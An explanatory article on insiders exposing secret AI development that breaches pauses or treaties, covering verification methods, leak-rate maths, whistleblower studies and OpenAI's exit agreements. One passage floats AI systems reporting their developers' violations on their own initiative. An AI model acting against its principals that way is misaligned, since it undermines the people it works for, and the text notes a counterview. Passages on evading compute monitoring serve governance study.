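# Insider disclosure of secret AI development: company whistleblowers and state secrecy

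## What could an insider reveal about secret AI development?

Insider disclosure of secret AI development occurs when someone with inside knowledge of an AI project tells an outsider that the project breaks a commitment to stop or limit such work. The commitment, or pause, may be a company's promise, a contract, a law or a treaty. The insider may be one of the developer's researchers, but a contractor who wires a data centre or a clerk at a chip supplier may also have the key information.

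Large-scale pauses remain proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The draft would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also forbid anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, high-end Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

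### Why a developer might carry on

A developer that has agreed to pause stands to gain most if it continues while everyone else stops. Game theorists call breaking such an agreement defection. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares states that cannot check on one another to the players in the prisoner's dilemma. Both players would prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

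Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, borrows a rule from inspection theory for when cheating pays. Write P for the chance of getting caught. A rational developer cheats when P × penalty is smaller than (1 − P) × gain, which rearranges to

P < gain / (gain + penalty).

If a developer values a secret model as much as it would lose from the penalty, a 50% chance of discovery is enough to deter it. If it values the model at nine times the penalty, the chance has to reach 90%. Insiders matter because they raise the chance of discovery. They may have to raise it further to deter a state than a company, since a government may expect a decisive military advantage from the model and only mild punishment from its rivals.

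Companies already keep much of their work to themselves for commercial reasons. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that using the most capable systems in-house, including to speed up AI research, brings advantages too valuable to give up. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small and self-selected (182 invitations went out), and keeping a model in-house does not itself breach a pause. But a company that was breaching a pause might look, from outside, much like one that had only stopped releasing products.

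### What a breach could look like

The most obvious form of covert development is an undeclared training run. The developer might use a hidden data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that disguising one as an ordinary industrial building is easier than sinking it in the sea or burying it in a mine. The developer might instead split the run across many small sites. Parshall calculates that a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft treaty's ceiling, would take about 130 sites of 16 chips each if it had to finish within two years and the developer could add memory freely.

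A developer could also misuse chips that it has declared. For example, a company could tell inspectors that it uses a cluster (a group of chips working together) only for inference, which means answering customers' questions with an existing model, and then train a new model on it. The company would not need a new building or a suspicious purchase to do this.

Research disguised as other work is harder to identify. A pause may ban research on better algorithms as well as large training runs, and algorithm research can need very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that around half the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. AI systems now also do a growing share of this research. OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and announced that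 month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had succeeded. A company under a pause could have such a system search for better training methods and record the hours as product maintenance.

An insider could also reveal that a developer had filed a false report with a regulator. The developer might have passed off a new model as an old one, or submitted safety tests that it ran on a different system.

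### What satellites, meters and chip records miss

Outsiders can detect some secret AI development. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that satellites can reliably detect undisguised facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because the cooling plant makes the building recognizable. But an installation of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container. Chip records help identify owners, and the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. However, in an effort limited to large sites, it has located the buildings that house only 15% of them, and an owner's name does not show what the chips are being used for.

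Hidden chips need electricity, and their power use can expose them. Sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households, and Parshall finds that grid data would almost always expose such an installation if it had its own meter. If it shares a meter with a factory that uses at least five times as much power, the grid data no longer show it directly. Inspectors who visited fewer than 3,000 of some 235,000 possible American hosts each year would still have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 130 hidden sites within two years, provided that they never miss a hidden site at a host they visit. These findings assume that inspectors can trust the grid data, which is reasonable when a government polices companies on its own soil but much less so when the government itself is the suspect.

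A power meter inside a declared data centre can detect AI training by its rhythm, because the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which this method caught at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise the researchers found still failed to hide training at least 87% of the time over a day, and in small-scale training it raised the computing power needed by 93 to 267%. These results are promising for catching a misused cluster, although the power traces came from a model and not from a working facility. However, an AI system searching for better algorithms is running inference, so on the meter it should look much like one answering customers.

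Insiders can reveal what a computing job was for, that it was concealed, and who gave the order to relabel it. Scher reviews 28 ways of verifying research limits and rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as likely the most effective for finding covert projects, though this is an informed judgement that has not been tested. Kimpson and colleagues give a reason to prefer sensors: whistleblower programs and interviews require inspectors to trust the operator's own staff. Still, tips and sensors fail for different reasons, and inspectors can use a tip to choose which of the 235,000 buildings to visit.

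### Who would witness it

Who knows depends on the kind of breach. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list some of the employees who would hold evidence of each. In condensed form:

| Breach | Insiders who would have information |
|---|---|
| False declarations about AI development or use | Researchers and engineers on the declared work; executives and officials who order or coordinate the deception; specialists who defeat the monitoring equipment |
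| Undeclared use of a known cluster | Researchers and engineers on the secret work, or on legitimate work altered to cover for it; executives and officials; monitoring specialists; staff who oversee or manage the cluster |
| Undeclared hardware | Researchers and engineers; executives and officials; monitoring specialists; data centre builders, maintenance and security staff; people who design and set up the cluster; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; finance, procurement and legal staff |

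A hidden data centre has by far the most witnesses, because people must build it and pay the invoices. Concealing it adds more witnesses. Parshall estimates that a hardware technician would visit each 16-chip site about once a year, and electricians, internet installers and building staff might also notice something odd. Baker and colleagues note that a developer putting a data centre under water might have to hire one of the few firms that know how. A false report may need only a handful of people. Baker and colleagues' table has no separate row for disguised research, which would fall under false declarations or undeclared use. Its likeliest witnesses are the researchers who set the task and the staff who allocate the chips.

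Published credits give an idea of normal team size, listing 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These counts probably leave out many suppliers and builders, but they also describe projects that nobody was trying to hide. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, identify small organisations and tight secrecy as the way to evade whistleblowers, and automation makes it easier to keep teams small. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain even if AI replaces the engineers, including the leaders and those who build and maintain the data centres. These people would be poor sources, because the leaders are committing the breach and the maintenance workers may not know what the machines are for.

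### Four ways of telling

The law treats different kinds of insider disclosure very differently. Whistleblowing is deliberately reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who might act on it, such as a regulator or an inspector. Leaking is passing confidential material to the press. A leak intended to stop a breach by exposing it is also whistleblowing, but people also leak out of vanity or to damage a colleague. A defector, in the Cold War sense rather than the sense of a party that breaks a pause, flees to another state and tells what they know. A spy usually stays at work and passes secrets to a foreign intelligence service, often under its direction. Staff may also reveal a breach unintentionally under questioning, so Baker and colleagues treat interviews separately from whistleblower programs.

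At a company, whistleblowing is fairly distinct from espionage, since an engineer who tells her own government that her employer has broken a pause has not betrayed her country. The two are harder to separate in a state program, because the parties entitled to know whether a state is keeping a treaty are foreign governments. The draft by Scher and colleagues would protect people who report to the coalition or to any member state, but their home country could treat the same report as espionage. They acknowledge that rewards for informants "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

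### From knowledge to response

To succeed in exposing secret AI development, an insider must know of it, recognise it as a breach, be willing to speak, reach someone safely, be believed, and prompt a response. If any of these steps fails, the development stays secret, at least until someone else tries to expose it.

How much an insider knows depends on how managers divide the work. Military and intelligence programs routinely use compartmentalisation, which gives each worker only the information the job requires. A company can do the same, but it has to impose this on staff who are used to talking to each other, without a system of security clearances to enforce it.

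To recognize a violation, an insider has to know what the pause forbids and what the developer has declared. Installing servers, for example, looks routine to a technician who does it every day. Baker and colleagues therefore propose letting employees check the declarations that bear on their own work. Company staff can at least read a public promise or a statute, but a state can classify the declaration along with the project, or tell its workers that a secret exemption covers them.

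Scher and colleagues hope that people inside a prohibited project will fear the technology enough to speak out. A company can deter them with the prospect of losing their careers, being sued or losing the value of their shares. A state can threaten prison and appeal to patriotism. Estimating how often people would speak out anyway requires arithmetic and the historical record.

A company employee may be able to reach someone safely just by phoning from home. Baker and colleagues warn that in a closely watched state program, encrypted internet tools do not protect a person who is on camera or whose computer has a hidden backdoor. They propose sending relevant staff on routine visits to a building that the inspectors control, so that a whistleblower does not stand out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programs with surveillance-resistant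 channels as feasible in under a year. That estimate looks optimistic for a state that will not let its staff attend. Company employees do not necessarily have better legal protection, however. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that existing American protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, though separate statutes cover military and intelligence staff, who are likely recruits for a secret state project.

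To be believed, an insider must reveal something the listener can check. A regulator who hears of a breach at a company can demand its logs and question its suppliers. But a foreign government that hears from a lone official has to consider that he may be mistaken or a plant, and the accused state can refuse to open its files.

Even a convincing report achieves nothing unless somebody acts on it. A government can raid a company or cut off its power, but no comparable authority exists above a state. Under the draft treaty, a suspected country must open a site within 24 hours once the Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection. The Council can call one only by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have only sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force,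 all of which the draft allows.

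## How likely is someone in a secret project to speak?

A secret shared by hundreds of people can come out even if each of them is very unlikely to reveal it. Suppose that N people know about a breach and that each has the same chance, p, of revealing it in a given year. Each person then stays silent through the year with probability 1 − p. If they all decide independently, the chance that everyone stays silent for t years is 1 − p multiplied by itself N × t times. In every other case somebody speaks, so

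chance of at least one disclosure = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt).

OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, which is a realistic value for N. If each has a 4 in a million chance of speaking in a given year, the chance that at least one speaks that year is about 0.1%. That rises to 25% if each person's chance is 1 in 1,000, and to 94% if it is 1 in 100. The table repeats the calculation for a team of 20 and for two other groups that Baker and colleagues counted.

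| People who know | p = 4 in a million | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.008% | 2% | 18% |
| 85 (GPT-4's "core" contributors) | 0.03% | 8% | 57% |
| 287 (all GPT-4 contributors) | 0.1% | 25% | 94% |
| 1,254 (all Gemini contributors) | 0.5% | 71% | over 99.9% |

The companies define contributors differently, and OpenAI's list leaves out the Microsoft staff who designed and ran the infrastructure for GPT-4's training.

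The formula depends only on the product N × t, so 100 people who keep a secret for three years run the same risk of disclosure as 300 who keep it for one. The chance of disclosure reaches 50% after about 700 person-years if p is 1 in 1,000, and after about 70 if p is 1 in 100. Some developers will be deterred only by a higher chance, such as the 90% chance of discovery in the earlier example. In a one-year project with 287 people, each person would need about a 1 in 125 chance of disclosing the secret to reach that level, even if every disclosure led to discovery.

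### Estimating the leak rate

The figure of 4 in a million comes from an attempt to test whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wrote the chance of exposure within t years as

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Here e is about 2.718. Grimes describes φ as the average number of leaks per year, but his expression for φ gives the chance of at least one leak in a year. That chance can't exceed 1, whereas a big enough project could average several leaks. As a result, his formula caps the chance of exposure in the first year at about 63%, however many people know. For 287 people, each with a 1 in 100 chance of leaking in a year, it gives 61%, while the simpler formula gives 94%. The two formulas give nearly the same result when leaks are rare.

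Grimes took his leak rates from three secrets that came out:

| Secret | People Grimes assumed | Years to exposure | Leaks per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
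| Unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

For each one he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, and solved for p. He chose large headcounts, such as the entire staff of the NSA, because he wanted the lowest leak rate consistent with the facts. He then used the lowest of the three values of p.

The answer depends largely on how many people knew the secret. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that only hundreds of NSA staff, or even tens, may have known about PRISM. With 300 people, the leak rate would be a hundred times higher, at about 1 in 2,400. If only the 28 agents who did the FBI's hair analysis knew about the laboratory's failings, the leak rate in that case would rise to about 1 in 230.

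Robbins also found a calculus error in the way Grimes treated groups that shrink as their members die. On Grimes's curves, the chance that such a group's secret has already come out eventually starts to fall, which is impossible. The mistake hardly affects Grimes's conclusions. He corrected it in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, but kept the same expression for φ.

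The choice of cases is a more serious problem. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen objects that nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so a sample of exposed ones may make people seem more likely to talk than they are. This error raises the estimate of p and the inflated headcounts lower it, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Hagen (2022) adds in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their results in medical journals and hid the truth mainly from their patients.

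Hagen also reports an objection from another philosopher, M Dentith, that none of the three people who spoke was a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI laboratory, had taken no part in the bad forensic work. This is good news for policing a pause, because N includes people who merely come across the secret at work, but it makes N even harder to count.

All three secrets belonged to American government bodies, two of them in intelligence or law enforcement. The range from 4 in a million to roughly 1 in 230 is therefore a very loose estimate for state employees, and Grimes gives no estimate for companies.

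### Shared silence

The formula assumes that each person decides independently whether to speak, but people on the same project share a culture, an employer and often the same fears. If one is too loyal or too frightened to speak, the others probably are too.

The chance of a disclosure can be much lower if willingness to speak varies between teams. Suppose half of all secret projects have loyal teams, in which each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of speaking per year, and the other half have uneasy teams, in which the chance is about 1 in 50. The average is still 1 in 100. But a loyal team of 287 has only a 3% chance of a disclosure within a year, while an uneasy team of that size is almost certain to have one. Someone who did not know which kind of team a developer had would put the chance at 51%, compared with 94% if each person independently had the average chance of speaking. Adding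 people raises the chance only slightly, to 56% with 1,254 people, because a loyal team of that size would still probably stay quiet.

People also influence one another once someone starts to talk. Engineers who learn in private that their colleagues share their doubts may be more willing to speak, and a second witness makes a report easier to believe. But a manager who fires the first person to complain may silence the rest.

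The formula should count only people who know enough to recognise the breach, so compartmentalisation works mainly by reducing N. Hagen makes this point about the supposed moon hoax. Grimes counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965, but Hagen guesses that perhaps a few hundred could have revealed a faked landing. At Grimes's own leak rate, the simple formula gives an 81% chance of disclosure within a year for 411,000 people and about 0.1% for 300.

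If p were 1 in 1,000, a developer that divided a project of GPT-4's size so that only 20 people understood its purpose would cut the yearly chance of disclosure from 25% to 2%. It could also lower p by choosing those 20 for their discretion. Baker and colleagues worry about this kind of violator, one that relies on a small group of vetted and closely watched people. Letting employees check the declarations relevant to their own work would raise N again, since someone who knew only part of the truth could then notice that it did not match a declaration.

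### Who speaks, and when

Studies of real whistleblowers give more detail on motives and timing than any formula can. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases picked at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. Beri and Baker spent one and a half to three hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, span 15 industries and are mostly American.

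At least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied were insiders, usually mid-level employees or executives, and their average age was 45. At least 26 acted partly for moral reasons. Because whistleblowers like to present themselves as principled, Beri and Baker also looked for other motives. They found that at least ten people also had a grudge, and eight had some financial incentive. Only four reported through a legal process that could have paid them a reward, which may explain why so few had a financial incentive.

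Before speaking, these people had to overcome social pressure (in 47–77% of cases), fear of retaliation (43–83%) and doubt that anyone would act on what they said (40–83%). The ranges are wide because the record is often unclear. The fear of retaliation was reasonable, since between 57% and 67% suffered it, most often as harassment or unjust dismissal. About half had their careers damaged, and at least four received death threats.

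At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, whereas at least 83% of the final ones went to an outsider. This suggests that many people tried internal channels and gave up on them. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end date, it lasted a median of three years and a mean of about seven. Taking three years to stop a breach of a pause would be too slow in many cases, since a developer can finish a large training run in months.

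Thirteen of the cases involved government bodies, 16 involved companies and one involved a nonprofit. Beri and Baker do not report motives or retaliation separately for each group, but some details allow a rough comparison. Three of the four people who received death threats worked for private companies, so company insiders can face danger too. Three of the four people who sought anonymity had revealed US government secrets, including Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, the two who later lost their anonymity. These numbers are too small to show which kind of insider is more willing to speak, and three of the 13 government cases come from the NSA alone.

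At least two-thirds of the cases involved organisations that had already had a whistleblower, and at least half involved ones that later had another. This fits with p varying between workplaces. However, the typical organisation in the sample had about 38,000 employees, and one would expect several whistleblowers at an employer of that size even if p were the same everywhere.

The largest weakness is that the lists contain only people who succeeded and became well known. The study includes no project whose staff all kept quiet, so it cannot be used to estimate p. It probably understates how many whistleblowers seek anonymity, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. It may also overstate how often employers retaliate, because dramatic dismissals attract reporters, or understate it, because people whose employers silenced them early would never make the lists.

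### Evidence from corporate fraud

Research on fraud partly fills this gap for companies, because economists have estimated how much fraud stays hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it. Employees did so in 17% of cases, the media and industry regulators in 13% each, auditors in 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, in 7%. The employees' share could be somewhat higher, because employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and analysts.

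The prospect of a financial reward clearly made employees more likely to expose fraud. In healthcare, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies often bill the government, and an American law, the False Claims Act, gives people who expose fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of the money it recovers. The successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that employees exposed more fraud after Congress strengthened their legal protection in 2002. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. A company that broke a pause would not necessarily be defrauding the government, so legislators would probably have to create a new reward for exposing it.

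The same economists later used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen audited about a fifth of America's large public companies until the Enron scandal destroyed it in 2001–02. Its former clients then had to hire new auditors, while journalists and investors searched their accounts for fraud. If those clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, any extra fraud found among them indicates how much is normally missed. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) conclude that only about a third is normally detected, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Even this may be too high, because the extra scrutiny probably missed some fraud.

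Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate for insiders. If a third of frauds come to light and employees expose 17% of those, employees expose about 6% of all frauds. Nobody knows how many people are typically aware of a fraud. If 20 people knew about each one for two years, 6% would imply a p of about 1 in 650. This is only an illustration, but it is closest to the 1 in 1,000 column of the table above.

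Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows how long a company can keep a secret. In 2006 its engineers began designing software that switched a diesel car's pollution controls fully on when it detected a laboratory test. About 11 million cars came to carry such software. In 2014 researchers from West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, published road tests of two Volkswagen models, one of which emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators pressed the company to explain for over a year. In August 2015 an employee told Californian officials about the software, against supervisors' instructions, and Volkswagen admitted the fraud the next month.

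When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the emissions case in 2017, it admitted that about 40 employees had deleted evidence. Suppose 40 people had known about the cheating throughout the eight years before road tests revealed the excess emissions. The chance that none of them would expose it was 4% if each had a 1 in 100 chance of doing so each year, and 73% if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance. The true number who knew is uncertain, and one famous case proves little about the average, but it is a reason not to assume that company secrets leak quickly.

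The researchers succeeded because the cars were on sale and anyone could measure their exhaust. A company that broke a pause might never release its secret model. Outsiders would then have little to measure beyond its chips and its power use.

### When AI does the research

Baker and colleagues warn that as AI systems become more capable of software engineering and AI research, projects may need fewer staff, which would make whistleblower programs less effective. A company could keep all its researchers and do more research, but a developer that wanted secrecy could choose a smaller team so that fewer people knew about the project.

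If AI allowed 30 people to do the work of 287, the chance of a disclosure within a year would fall from 25% to 3% if each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of disclosing that year, and from 94% to 26% if each had a 1 in 100 chance. If the work also took half as long, the 3% and 26% figures would roughly halve. The developer could also be more selective about whom it told. Automation helps most to conceal breaches that use chips the developer has already declared, since a hidden data centre still needs people to build it.

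AI systems might themselves report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with a breach and to try to report it. A developer determined to cheat could remove or skip this training, although the people who did so would become potential witnesses. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because its judgement is not yet good enough and society has not prepared for such reports. Reporting by AI systems looks more workable at a company, where a regulator could test the models and give them a channel for reports, than in a state program that trains its own models and controls every connection to the outside.

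## How have AI companies used contracts and equity to keep people quiet?

AI companies have discouraged insiders from speaking out mainly through contracts and shares. Staff normally sign a non-disclosure agreement when they join, promising not to reveal confidential information. Some companies have also asked for a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, even using public facts. OpenAI went further than others. Until May 2024, it told departing staff that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed both agreements.

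### OpenAI's exit terms

OpenAI paid its staff largely in units, which entitled the holder to part of the company's future profits. Each unit vested, or became the employee's own, after a set period of work. People in the technology industry usually assume that an employer can't take back vested equity, just as it can't take back last year's salary. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, found that OpenAI had given itself several ways to take back vested units. Her article of 22 May 2024, which North County Cruisers republished, draws on hundreds of pages of leaked documents.

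The power came from the incorporation papers of the company that held the units. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed them in April 2023. People who left would lose their vested units unless, within 60 days, they signed a general release, which is normally a promise not to sue over past grievances. The papers also let OpenAI cancel the units of anyone it dismissed, and gave it complete discretion over who could take part in share sales.

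Departing employees then received a letter repeating the 60-day condition, along with exit papers that went well beyond a promise not to sue. The papers barred signers from ever criticising OpenAI, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to a passage in Piper's first article that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. In exchange, signers kept units they had already earned.

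OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative insisted on the deadline. Another asked for two more weeks and got a warning that not signing could affect their equity.

Most people signed. When one person refused and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI said he could keep his units but threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional events at which a private company's shareholders can sell. Units he couldn't sell would be worth little to him until the company went public, which could take years. The tactic also let OpenAI still truthfully say it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

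A court might not have enforced the agreement. Contract law generally requires each side to give something new, and OpenAI was offering people what they already owned, though the company could have replied that employees had accepted the units on those terms. One former employee who signed later received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. But someone with a week to decide and perhaps millions of dollars at stake might well have been unwilling to test that in court.

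Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the threat to equity dated from 2019. The company therefore kept it from the public for about five years, even though everyone who signed the papers and the managers and lawyers who handled departures knew about it.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, left the company in spring 2024 after losing confidence in how its leaders would handle very powerful AI, and he declined to sign. He wrote online that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would say. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85% of his family's net worth. *The New York Times* later valued the equity at about $1.7 million.

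Kokotajlo's refusal did not release him from the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI, so he had risked $1.7 million for the right to express opinions and discuss public facts. Another former OpenAI researcher, who did sign the non-disparagement agreement, has argued that confidentiality agreements restrict safety criticism more, because they cover anything a person observed at work. During a pause, an engineer who reported a forbidden training run would be revealing a confidential fact, so her non-disclosure agreement would restrict her even if she had never signed a non-disparagement agreement.

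### What OpenAI withdrew

Piper's first article appeared on 17 May 2024. Altman apologised the next day, writing that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Kwon told staff that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Four days after the apology, Piper published documents that made these accounts hard to accept. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, Kwon had signed a letter setting out the 60-day condition, and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the non-disclosure agreement.

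Some former staff did not believe Altman, though executives do sign papers they have not read closely. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve of them asked in April 2025 to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One, Todor Markov, declared to the court that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew.

Within a week of the first article, OpenAI had promised never to cancel vested units, whether or not the holder had signed. It had also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the clauses they had already signed, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

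Confidentiality agreements stayed in force. OpenAI did not at first promise equal access to share sales, saying only that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it did not expect this to change. CNBC reported in June that the company would let current and former staff sell on equal terms.

The release was also only partial for one person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017. The email they received lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so they could not announce the release without breaking the contract, and they kept quiet until the company gave permission. OpenAI told later employees that it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all, though some critics pointed out that a company can change its intentions.

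### The complaint to the SEC

In summer 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's contracts. SEC Rule 21F-17(a) prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. The SEC has applied the rule to private companies as well as listed ones.

*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), by the whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, summarises the complaint. It alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. It also alleged that OpenAI made staff keep the unlawful agreements confidential and give up the rewards Congress offers for reporting fraud.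 The lawyers wanted the SEC to inspect every such contract, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and make the company tell past and present employees of their right to report.

Senator Charles Grassley (2024) followed up in August with a letter asking Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictions, how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities since 2023, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced.

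The SEC does not appear to have announced a penalty against OpenAI over the agreements, though it does not normally reveal whether it has investigated a complaint. OpenAI's changes in May would not by themselves have ruled out a penalty. The SEC's first case of this kind, in 2015, ended in a penalty for the engineering company KBR even though the company had agreed to correct its contracts.

Recent penalties suggest that the rule is a weak deterrent. In May 2026 the SEC fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker for making 148 departing employees waive any whistleblower reward. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) notes that the fine was $148,000, or $1,000 per contract, and that many earlier penalties were much larger. J.P. Morgan, for example, paid $18 million in January 2024. At Foot Locker's rate, the fine for a thousand illegal agreements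 would be $1 million, which is less than the value of Kokotajlo's equity.

The rule would also protect only some reports about a pause. Breaking a pause is not in itself securities fraud, but it could be if the company had told investors it was complying. An employee could then report it to the SEC whatever her contract said.

### Terms at other companies

Anthropic has said that it never made vested equity depend on a non-disparagement agreement. But one of its co-founders acknowledged in July 2024 that the company had routinely put such clauses in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It began removing them in June 2024, allowed people to say they had signed one, and promised not to enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. It would still honour agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Under Anthropic's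 Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages risks from its models, external reviewers of its risk reports must keep confidential information secret but may publish criticism, including of how the company treated them.

Less is public about the other large developers. *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind made some staff in Britain wait up to a year, with pay, before joining a competitor. These noncompete clauses do not forbid criticism, but they make it harder to resign in protest and keep working in the field. Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at xAI, said in February 2025 that he had resigned after the company told him to delete a post or lose his job. The post was his personal ranking of AI models and included xAI's Grok 3, which had not yet been released.

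Meta offers the clearest example of a company enforcing a promise not to criticise it. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause in 2017 and published a highly critical memoir in March 2025. Within days, Meta obtained an emergency order from a private arbitrator that stopped her from promoting the book. A British member of parliament, Louise Haigh, later said that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The book still became a bestseller. The same kind of clause could apply to someone who wrote about a breach of a pause on AI development, though her case did not involve one.

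### How equity silences people without a clause

Shares can discourage disclosure even if no contract mentions criticism. A company usually grants equity that vests over several years, and an employee who leaves or is dismissed loses whatever has not yet vested. Suppose an engineer receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If she reports a breach after one year and the company finds a pretext to dismiss her, she loses $3 million. Even a lawful pay system gives her a strong reason to wait, and the company may finish the forbidden model before her shares vest.

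Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there and two months before his first shares would have vested, and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he no longer stood to gain from a rise in Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety.

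Vested shares can also keep people quiet, because a serious accusation may lower the shares' value. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares. He could not sell them until OpenAI had gone public and a further waiting period, the lock-up, had ended. He said publicly that AI companies were overvalued and that their shares could plausibly fall by half, which would cost him about $350,000. An employee who revealed that a company had broken a pause might cause a similar fall, and colleagues and friends who held shares would lose money too.

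Coxon and Ho show that some people will speak despite the cost, but we wouldn't know about anyone who stayed quiet to protect their shares. Neither man revealed a breach of any commitment. Once a developer has gone public and the lock-up has ended, former staff can sell their shares without its permission, so its financial hold over them should weaken. This is already the case at Google and Meta, although they can still use unvested shares to influence current staff.

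### Contracts compared with secrecy law

Agreements like OpenAI's do for a company some of what classification does for a state, but they work differently:

| | Company contracts | State secrecy law, chiefly in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who must keep quiet | People who signed | Anyone with access to the secrets, and in some circumstances people who obtain them without permission |
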